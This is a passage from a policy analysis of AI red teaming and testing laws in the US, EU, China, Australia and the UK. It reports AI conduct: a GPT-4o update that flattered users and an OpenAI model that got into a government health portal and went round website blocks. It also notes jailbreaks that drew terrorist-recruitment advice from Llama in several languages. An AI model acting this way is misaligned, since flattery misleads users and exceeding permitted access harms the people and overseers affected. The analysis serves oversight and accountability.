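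This definition is fairer to both sides, because a developer can't deny its own documentation. It also brings the exercise closer to an audit. But a tester who objects to the intent itself has no flaw to report. If a company openly designs a system to screen out tenants with a history of complaining about repairs, and the system does so reliably, the system is not flawed under this definition.

### Harm that no single conversation shows

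Some harms don't appear in any one answer. Suppose a city's SNAP chatbot fails to mention an emergency payment to 30 per cent of applicants who write fluent English and 35 per cent of those who write broken English. Each omission looks like an ordinary mistake. The unfairness is in the difference between the two rates, which a tester can see only by comparing many conversations.

Statisticians can estimate how many. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap, at the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, the number of conversations needed in each group is:

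*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The bracket after them measures how much the two rates vary by luck, and the 0.05 at the end is the gap between them. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple the number of conversations needed.

At DEF CON, the organisers labelled 11 of the 21 challenges as relevant to discrimination. Only the Overcorrection challenge asked testers to compare a model's treatment of a majority and a minority group. It produced 191 conversations, or about 24 for each of the eight models, which were enough to find an obvious inconsistency but far too few to detect a gap of five percentage points.

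A program could easily send the 2,740 messages, so this kind of discrimination can be tested for, though not easily by people looking for striking failures. But a program would measure only the chatbot's answers. If caseworkers trust the bot's advice more about some applicants than others, the city will find out only from records of who received benefits.

Other harms take time to appear. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed OpenAI's checks. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't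 specifically flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and chose to release the update.

A tester who spends an hour with a model doesn't experience the harm that flattery can do over time. A single flattering reply is hard to call a failure, because most people enjoy praise and it is sometimes deserved. The danger is to someone whom the model tells every day for a month that their family is against them or that they no longer need their medication. OpenAI's trial did involve real users, but it partly measured whether they liked the model, so flattery would have improved the result.

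Still, the case is less damaging to red teaming than it first appears, because the people who talked to the model noticed something that the measurements missed. A year earlier, the organisers at DEF CON had also reported the underlying tendency of models to give "agreeable" answers to users who sounded sure of themselves, and OpenAI had supplied a model for that event. OpenAI lacked a measure of the problem and a rule that testers' doubts could delay a release. It said afterwards that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, but this is a promise about its own procedure, which it can change.

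NIST's pilot offers a small comparison between red teaming and two other ways of finding faults. NIST also tested each application with a set of fixed prompts and had ordinary people use it for everyday tasks. In three worked examples, NIST scored the risk that the application was unreliable from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest).

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red team | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
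| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method produced the highest score once. For the television guide, ordinary users' impressions of the application raised the score, while the annotators who read the transcripts rated it about the same as they had in the red-team sessions. These are single examples from a pilot, and nobody knows which score is closest to the truth. But they suggest that an authority relying on red teaming alone would miss some of what everyday users experience.

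Even ARIA leaves out effects on people who never use the application. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* says the programme might later examine effects on the workforce, if it has the resources. A translator who loses work to a chatbot can't demonstrate the harm by prompting it, because the chatbot may cause that harm by translating well.

### Whether to use a system at all

Red teaming usually starts after someone has decided to build the system, but Majumdar and colleagues want it to start earlier. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages (first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement) and would have a red team challenge the plans at each one. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who wants the system and why, and what the organisation must never allow it to do. At the design stage, it would ask how people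 might come to rely on the system too much, and whether the planned oversight would work in practice.

This would be a return to the military practice of questioning plans. Singh and colleagues make a related point about accidents. Researchers who studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger examined the normal routines of the people in charge as well as the faulty equipment. If routines can cause an accident, a team that examines only the equipment will miss part of the cause.

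If New York City had followed this advice before 2023, someone might have asked whether business owners needed a chatbot or just a better-staffed helpline. But it's unclear what the city would have done if the red team had recommended the helpline. Majumdar and colleagues write that organisations don't have to address every risk that red teamers identify, though they benefit from knowing about them. That is reasonable for a company choosing between features. But when a city is deciding how to treat its residents, the red team is only advising the same officials who wanted the chatbot, and the residents still have no vote on the decision.

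Singh and colleagues found this limit in public exercises too. After interviewing 26 people and observing three public red-teaming events, they concluded that such events let the public judge systems that companies have already built, but not shape those still in development. They ask whether the public in these events is something to protect or a resource to use. They see value in the events as education, because participants learn how models fail and can use them more carefully. They also propose a wider public discussion of what level of safety people can reasonably expect, starting from the harms people meet in everyday life. Because the study rests on interviews and observation, it can't show how often public events change a product, but it describes what participants could and couldn't influence.

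### Widening the red team

A defender of red teaming can accept most of this but blame narrow red teams. Engineers who overlook harms to minorities could invite minorities to take part, and English speakers who miss failures in Telugu could invite Telugu speakers. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, drawing on three exercises that Humane Intelligence ran with public bodies in late 2024. They argue that in-house teams are too uniform and favour the developer's categories of harm, and that general lists of harms don't fit the norms of particular places.

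The first exercise was the public part of NIST's ARIA pilot. Any adult living in the United States could join online, and 457 people enrolled. The organisers then drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise that October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security in Arlington, Virginia. Two teams attacked products that four companies had volunteered, looking for six categories of risk. They also judged whether NIST's AI 600-1 framework, a list of risks, was useful for planning attacks. In the third exercise, the Singapore government's media and technology authority worked with partner institutes to look for cultural bias in nine countries and languages.

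The second exercise in particular shows what a wider group can find. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells an investigation by the magazine WIRED, the testers found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model explained how to join terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The testers also criticised the definitions they were working with, reporting that some of NIST's risk categories were too vague to use.

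One of them described the experience in a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, which puts the first round at over 500 people, somewhat more than Kennedy and colleagues do. The writer, who has a doctorate in the humanities, was struck that developers now have to worry about someone with that training breaking their models. This supports the case for open recruitment. But the organisers chose the finalists by how many failures they could produce, which selects for skill with prompts. A tenant who had suffered from an automated decision could have entered the first round, but would have earned no points for that experience. Kennedy and colleagues say that the finalists still came from a broad range of backgrounds and disciplines, and with only 30 places there was a trade-off between skill and variety.

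Their paper is brief and gives almost no results, so it can't show that these exercises found more than in-house teams would have. Its authors include organisers of the exercises and an official of the Singapore authority. They report that the Singapore exercise produced data for new benchmarks and identified areas for further work, which the government there is pursuing. If so, the participants' findings reached someone who could use them.

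### A report that never came out

The report on the Arlington testers' findings was never published, according to a participant's post from September 2025, *unofficial publication* (2025). The post is first-hand evidence, and it agrees with WIRED's account as retold by The Decoder. Kennedy and colleagues described the exercise's design in October, but still identified its sponsor only as an undisclosed partner in the US government. NIST published its report on the ARIA pilot in November 2025, but that report covers the tests with spoilers, meals and travel plans, whereas the unpublished one concerned commercial products and named risks.

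The reason the report was held back is less certain. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and the participant hinted at the same reason by noting in the post that it was January 2025. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The timing fits a political motive, but the evidence for one comes from unnamed sources, and NIST might have delayed the report anyway, given its earlier difficulty releasing such studies.

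In July 2025, the new administration published an AI action plan that called for much the same kind of testing. It also called for NIST to remove the terms "misinformation", "diversity, equity, and inclusion" and "climate change" from its risk framework. At DEF CON, six of the 21 challenges had "misinformation" in their names, and these accounted for more than a fifth of all conversations. A government can therefore keep red teaming but drop a public concern from it by editing the list of risks. Volunteers could still test for false claims about voting, but fewer official exercises would include that task.

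Some later official exercises have had a narrower subject. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works with AI developers on testing, describes a competition to attack AI agents and their defences. Security is a legitimate public concern, and competitions suit it well because it is fairly clear when someone has hijacked an agent. Competitions are less suited to the disputes about fairness that the wider red team was supposed to bring in.

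### Giving feedback and having a say

People can take part in testing in two ways. In one, an organiser collects their prompts, ratings or complaints and uses them to improve the system. The 2023 Adversarial Nibbler challenge, for instance, gathered prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. In the other, people discuss what they want from the technology and who should be accountable for it. A February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, came closer to this by combining red teaming with a discussion of how AI might be used in Black communities. The DEF CON exercise had elements of both, since many participants came to learn, but its fixed challenges and points made it mostly a way of collecting failures.

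Collecting more feedback is not the same as having a discussion, as an update to GPT-4o shows. OpenAI said that the update used a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A very large number of people had in effect taken part, and their ratings helped make the model more flattering. Each rating recorded whether someone liked an answer at that moment. If OpenAI had asked the same people whether they wanted an adviser who nearly always agreed with them, many would probably have said no.

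Deliberation has a different weakness: nobody has to act on its conclusions. A group of residents could spend a weekend studying the city's SNAP chatbot and conclude that the money should go to caseworkers. Unless an official has to answer them, the city can launch the chatbot anyway. The event might even help the city, which could then say it had consulted the public.

People without formal power can sometimes get an AI system changed. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users within days, amid user complaints and without an order from a regulator. But those users were customers, the flattery was easy to see and share, and the company could easily return to the previous version. The tenants harmed by New York's chatbot had none of these advantages, and the city acted far more slowly.

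Wider participation can close part of the gap. It helps most with harms that the usual testers don't notice, such as failures in languages they don't speak. It also helps with disputed definitions, because people who live with a harm can explain what the official category leaves out, although someone still has to settle the disagreement. Inviting more testers to a weekend event adds little for harms that build up over months or appear only in comparisons between groups. Long-term records of how people use a system would be more useful for these. Wider participation also has little effect on the decision whether to use the system, unless someone is required to follow the participants' conclusions.

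Participants could have more say without having a veto. The Arlington and Singapore exercises had the same organiser and took place within months of each other, but what happened to their findings depended largely on the governments involved. A right for testers to publish after giving the company time for repairs would have protected the Arlington report from a change of president. Participants could also help write the list of targets, and the authority that sponsors an exercise could be required to explain publicly why it rejects a finding.

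## What adversarial testing do laws require?

Few laws require red teaming outright. The European Union's AI Act does, for the most capable general-purpose models. Three American states require developers to publish how they assess risk, and one of them, Illinois, also requires an outside audit. China sets tests made up of questions, with pass marks, and New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of their hiring software. These laws require companies to do very different things, although politicians and journalists tend to call all of it "mandatory testing".

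The table compares the laws by who must act, what standard applies, who does the testing or checking, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad.

| Law | Who must act | Standard | Who tests or checks | Who sees the result | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Developers of the largest models | Federal guidance | The developer | The federal government | Nothing automatic |
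| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | The state of the art, and risk limits the developer sets | The developer and, with exceptions, outsiders | The EU's AI Office | No release until the risk is acceptable |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The developer's own published framework | The developer; in Illinois an outside auditor checks compliance | The public, in summary | Nothing automatic, but fines for breaking the law's duties |
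| Australia's proposal (2026) | Frontier developers operating there | Not yet set | Independent evaluators | Not yet set | Not yet set |
| China's standard for generative AI services | Providers of chatbots and similar services to the public | Fixed numbers of questions and pass rates | The provider or a firm it hires, then officials | The internet regulator | No registration, so no public launch |
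| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | A fixed formula without a pass mark | An independent auditor | The public | Nothing under this law |

### A duty to report, but not to test

The American government briefly had a right to see red-team results. Under the 2023 executive order, companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report how those models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from NIST. Until NIST had written the guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons and the discovery of software flaws, but the order didn't require them to run these tests.

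In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a change in federal direction, towards American leadership in AI and the removal of barriers to its development. The reporting duty was easy to remove because it rested on one president's order, which the next president could cancel. If it had been a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

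### California, New York and Illinois

States have since passed their own laws. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and none of them requires a company to red-team its models.

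SB 53 requires large frontier developers, defined as those that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside assessors took part.

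In California, red teaming is a legal duty only if a company commits to it in its own framework. Companies must follow their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company commits to two weeks of outside red teaming before every release, doing only one week is a breach. A vague framework leaves much less to enforce, and companies were already writing vaguely about outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Google DeepMind as providing for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI "when available and feasible". A prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach of either commitment.

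This arrangement also gives a careful company a reason to promise less testing than it does. A developer that red-teams every model for three months can write "as appropriate" in its framework and avoid risking a fine if it has to cut an exercise short. Its published framework would look no better than that of a competitor that barely tests.

There is a decent argument for writing the law this way. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench the wrong practice, while waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. It presents SB 53 as an answer to this dilemma. The law lets companies design their own practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies power to check it. If a statute had fixed the tests used in 2023, companies would probably now have to run some that their models recognise as tests.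 But the approach works only if somebody checks the disclosures and lawmakers act on what they learn, because otherwise a company can keep publishing modest commitments and meeting them.

New York's law is similar but stricter on timing. Developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, against California's 15 days, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a bad enough test result could have made a release illegal. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. The final law requires developers to disclose how they handle such results but lets them decide whether to release the model.

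Illinois also requires large developers each year to "retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks and reporting. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls it the first state law with such a requirement, which starts in 2028. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that ten biologists will try to get weapons advice from each new model. The auditor can check whether all ten did so and whether managers saw their report. The quoted text does not require the auditor to attack the model or decide whether ten biologists were enough. The audit could still be valuable, because a company under pressure to release a product may skip tests it has promised, and outsiders would otherwise have no way of knowing.

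The state laws also cover a narrow range of harms. In California, a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes its developer's control. The risk that a chatbot would tell thousands of landlords to turn away tenants with housing vouchers does not qualify.

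### Europe's duty to attack the model

The clearest duty to red-team is in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. A company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce such risks. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

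The duty falls on the company that provides the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a business that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases. A European city that licensed a model and built a benefits chatbot on it would therefore normally not have to do adversarial testing under Article 55. The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, including software that decides who is eligible for public benefits, but they probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that only explains the benefits rules.

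Article 55 leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Companies can follow the Code or show that they comply in some other way (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026.

Even the Code doesn't require red teaming by name. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists it as one of several example methods, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. But signatories must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and check whether their safeguards hold up under attacks such as jailbreaking, and it would be hard to do both without something most people would call red teaming.

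The Code is more specific about test quality. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and they must reduce the chance that the model deceives them during the test. They should have enough computing power to repeat long runs and, where appropriate, access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for testing.

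Signatories must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Companies also have to consider a longer list of risks, including those to privacy and public mental health and the risk of discrimination, and decide which are systemic risks from their model. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, might count as a mental health risk. But a company could also conclude that flattery is a product fault and too minor for this process, at least until regulators or courts say otherwise.

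Signatories must have qualified outsiders evaluate the model as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. The first applies when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which the company establishes partly by comparing their scores on light benchmarks. The reference model must usually have been through the full assessment, but a model on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve if there are no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The second exception applies when the company has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

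Both exceptions are understandable, because a month of outside testing on a slightly smaller copy of an old model achieves little and skilled evaluators are scarce. But the first relies on the quick benchmarks that red teaming is supposed to improve on, so if those benchmarks miss an unexpected new behaviour, outside evaluators won't have a chance to find it. The second could let a company avoid outside testing by offering terms that good evaluators won't accept. The Code suggests an early public call for evaluators, open for 20 business days, as evidence of a real search. This makes such avoidance harder but not impossible.

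It is also uncertain what outside evaluators will get to see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have limited access, information and time, and criticizes the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The criticism is mostly fair. The Code does list forms of access, such as access to a model's internal activations and its written reasoning, but the words "as appropriate" could allow a company to withhold them and argue about it later.

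After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access for further study, again unless the model counts as similarly safe. A company generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This resembles the right to publish that the Arlington testers lacked in 2024, but it binds companies, whereas the Arlington report stalled inside a government.

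If the tests reveal an unacceptable risk, the company must not release the model, or must restrict or withdraw it as necessary, until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level and assessed it again. This is a much stronger consequence than anything in the American state laws. But the company writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It has to justify them, leave a safety margin for errors in testing, and send its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can challenge the criteria, but a company with lenient ones could find serious flaws, document them properly and still conclude that it may proceed.

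The AI Office needs staff who understand a company's criteria well enough to challenge them. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. They warned that hundreds of models might cross the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Without enough specialists, the AI Office would have to accept many of the reports it receives without checking them.

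### Ways round the European duties

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) red teamed the AI Act itself, looking for ways a company could obey its wording while defeating its purpose. They found three levels at which a company might try this. It can arrange its product so that the Act doesn't apply, claim an exemption, such as those for open-source and research work, or accept that the Act applies but aim for a category with lighter duties.

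At the first level, a company might add a person to the process. The Act defines an AI system partly by its autonomy, so the company could argue that software that only advises an employee isn't an AI system. Yew and colleagues worry that this wouldn't reduce the danger, because people rely too heavily on such advice. The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers supports this concern, since the chatbot's wrong suggestions misled people who had the final say.

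For Article 55, the third level matters most. A developer could keep its training just under the computing threshold, or use more computing power to run the model and less to train it. This wouldn't help the makers of today's strongest models, which are far over the threshold, but it might tempt a company near it. A developer might also keep its best model in-house and sell Europeans the products it helps to make. The Commission's guidance rules out some of this, since the duties also cover models used internally for processes essential to providing a product or service to others.

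Yew and colleagues describe an earlier case of this behavior. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that didn't meet the legal definition. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far, because the law is so new. Regulators can use their list to decide where to look, but it doesn't measure how many companies have used any of these methods. A large developer that wants European customers may find it easier to run the tests.

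### Australia's proposal

In November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for a law that would place six duties on frontier developers operating there. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists them: security controls, management of serious model risks, independent evaluation, fast incident reports, published safety frameworks, and compliance with standards that the government would update as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce the duties.

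The plan followed an incident in which an OpenAI model got into a government health statistics portal in June. OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). The incident explains the duty to report better than the duty to allow evaluation. With a fast report, officials would have known about the intrusion in June. An outside evaluation might have revealed beforehand that the model tended to get round blocks on websites, but only if the evaluators had tested it during training.

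Australia has announced that AI developers will have to let others evaluate their models, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). This differs from Article 55, under which the developer must do the testing itself. Outside evaluators with a right of access might ask questions that the developer would rather avoid, but someone has to find and pay them. The government hasn't yet decided who they would be, how much access they would get, or whether a bad result could keep a model out of the country. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, reports that the regulator would work with Australia's AI Safety Institute and could impose "significant" penalties, but the government has published no amounts.

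If Australia sets firm rules on these points, its law could be stricter than California's. But it could also end up requiring only brief access for an evaluator, so it is too early to count it as a red-teaming law.

### China's question banks

China's rules are far more exact. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The details are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and builds on a 2024 technical document. The standard is formally only recommended, but officials use it when they decide on registrations, so a company that ignored it would be unlikely to get its service approved.

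The provider has to build three banks of questions and draw a random sample from each.

| What the test checks | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the service refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

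The standard also requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent of those items must be acceptable.

The third test is needed because a chatbot could pass the second by refusing everything. Its questions have to cover China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health. A provider therefore has to make the chatbot answer political questions in ways the authorities accept, and can't avoid trouble by having it refuse them all.

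The 31 risks fall into five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, damage to the country's image, terrorism, ethnic hatred and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first group and at least 20 for each risk in the other groups.

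Chinese users therefore get some protection that the American state laws don't offer, because providers must test for discrimination and privacy violations before launch. But providers must also test for political obedience, and an accurate account of how the army killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would very likely count as a failure. Because the standard treats criticism of the government as a danger, more thorough testing would only make the censorship more reliable.

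Every testing duty depends on somebody's list of harms, not only those in authoritarian states. When the Trump administration called for removing "misinformation" from NIST's risk framework, it was also deciding which failures official testers should look for, though this was far milder and Americans remain free to test for whatever they like. Companies make this choice themselves if a law requires only that they "test for harm", but a detailed list gives it to whoever controls the list. Elections, courts and a free press make it easier to contest a bad list, which is one reason the same testing duty could be reasonable in one country and oppressive in another.

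The Chinese assessment is closer to a benchmark than to red teaming. The provider writes the questions in advance, so a tester doesn't have to adapt to the model's replies, and a provider could choose easy questions. A service can also pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000.

A company that runs its own test can also exploit luck. Suppose a chatbot fails to refuse 7 per cent of the questions it should refuse, which is above the permitted 5 per cent. In a sample of 300, it will average 21 failures, and it passes with 15 or fewer. The chance of this is about 10 per cent. If the company quietly drew ten fresh samples and reported only the best, the chance that at least one passed would be:

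1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 0.65

The authorities partly remedy this by asking their own questions. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were putting batches of questions to companies' models during the review. A provider that doesn't know the questions in advance can't prepare for them as easily, and its registration depends on the outcome. European and American regulators could adopt this practice without the list of risks.

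### New York City's missing audits

A precise legal standard has little effect if nobody checks whether companies follow it. The best-documented example is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. Under the law, employers and employment agencies that screen candidates with automated tools must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates.

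The audit is a calculation rather than an attack. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor works out the selection rate, meaning the share of candidates whom the tool puts forward. The auditor then compares it with the rate for the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool puts forward 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Red teamers at DEF CON could hardly make this sort of comparison between groups. American officials have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb and treat a lower ratio as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. Under that law, an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although the published figure might help a rejected candidate to sue under discrimination law.

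For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5 per cent, and notices from 13.

The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used automated tools. Others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. Under the city's rules, this roughly means that the tool's output outweighs every other factor or overrules a person's judgement. Employers make this assessment themselves and don't have to publish it. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or in breach, and this uncertainty is the "null compliance" of the title.

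Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may really have ratios that high. But an employer with a poor ratio has good reasons to stop using the tool or decide that the law never covered it, and in either case the ratio stays private. Dropping a biased tool would be a success for the law and reclassifying it would not, but the public record looks the same in both cases. Legislators who judge hiring software by the published audits could therefore greatly underestimate how biased it is.

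In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, published a report on the city's enforcement, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The city's consumer protection department had looked at 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. These are only possible cases because the staff faced some of the same uncertainty as the students, but a few borderline cases can't explain such a large difference.

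The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to raise a concern about a hiring tool, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. Better operators would probably help only a little, because a candidate who gets a rejection email usually can't tell whether software made the decision, and has little reason to complain if the employer never posted a notice. A fine of $500 for a first violation also gives an employer little reason to pay for an audit that might embarrass it.

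The city could fix much of this without changing the test. It could require every employer that uses screening software to declare it, even those that believe they are exempt, and check a random sample of the declarations. Missing audits would then be informative, because employers without one would have had to give a reason.

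## What can public testing bodies do with what they find?

New York City could fine employers that lacked bias audits, but it hardly looked for them. By contrast, the British government's AISI employs some of the most experienced testers of advanced models in the world, but it can't order a company to change a model, whatever its testers find.

Its closest counterparts are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the United States, and the European Commission's AI Office. The four powers that matter most for such a body are seeing a model before the public does, publishing what it finds, ordering changes and stopping a release.

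| Power | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | No routine power; it can demand access to models on the market |
| Publish findings | Yes | Yes | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| Order changes | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Stop a release | No | No | No advance approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

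The British and American bodies have the same formal powers and often work together. AISI lists joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release in late 2024, and a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026.

### The American framework and the European powers

In August 2026 the White House finished a framework for testing, before general release, whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. An executive order of 2 June had set the deadline, and officials met it a few weeks after AI agents broke into real companies, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government invites companies to take part, but they can decline, and the invitation gives officials no power to hold back a model that proves alarmingly good at hacking.

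The framework also covers only how well a model can hack, not whether it will attack someone without permission.

The European Commission can do much more. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through the AI Office. The Office can start by asking a company for documents and holding a "structured dialogue" about its testing and safeguards. If the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The company then has to provide access, which can extend to the source code. A panel of scientists can also prompt an investigation by sending the Office an alert.

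After that, the Commission can request that the company meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request that a company reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. The Act calls these requests, but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

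These powers mostly apply once a model is on the European market. Unlike a medicines regulator, the AI Office doesn't approve products in advance, although companies that follow the Code of Practice send it their safety reasoning. There is also little experience to judge the powers by. In early December 2026, the Commission was still preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg.

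### Ten gaps in the British system

Britain's voluntary arrangement dates from the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where developers agreed to submit new models to the institute, according to a statement by the chair of the Commons science committee carried by wired-gov. The following year, the committee raised concerns about press reports that the institute couldn't get access to some developers' models, Computer Weekly reported. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that didn't submit its models for testing before release.

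In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the AI Security Institute statutory powers. The minister answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point where people use them (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Sector regulators are well placed to deal with many AI harms. A financial regulator, for example, can judge a bank's loan software. But if AISI finds that a general-purpose model sometimes attacks strangers' computers, it isn't obvious which regulator should deal with it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that many regulators are responsible for some AI harms, but no single body coordinates them. It also criticises developers' freedom to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems and are often less able to spot a risk.

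Another parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, took up the question in October 2026. According to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees, then four large developers, then AISI and government officials.

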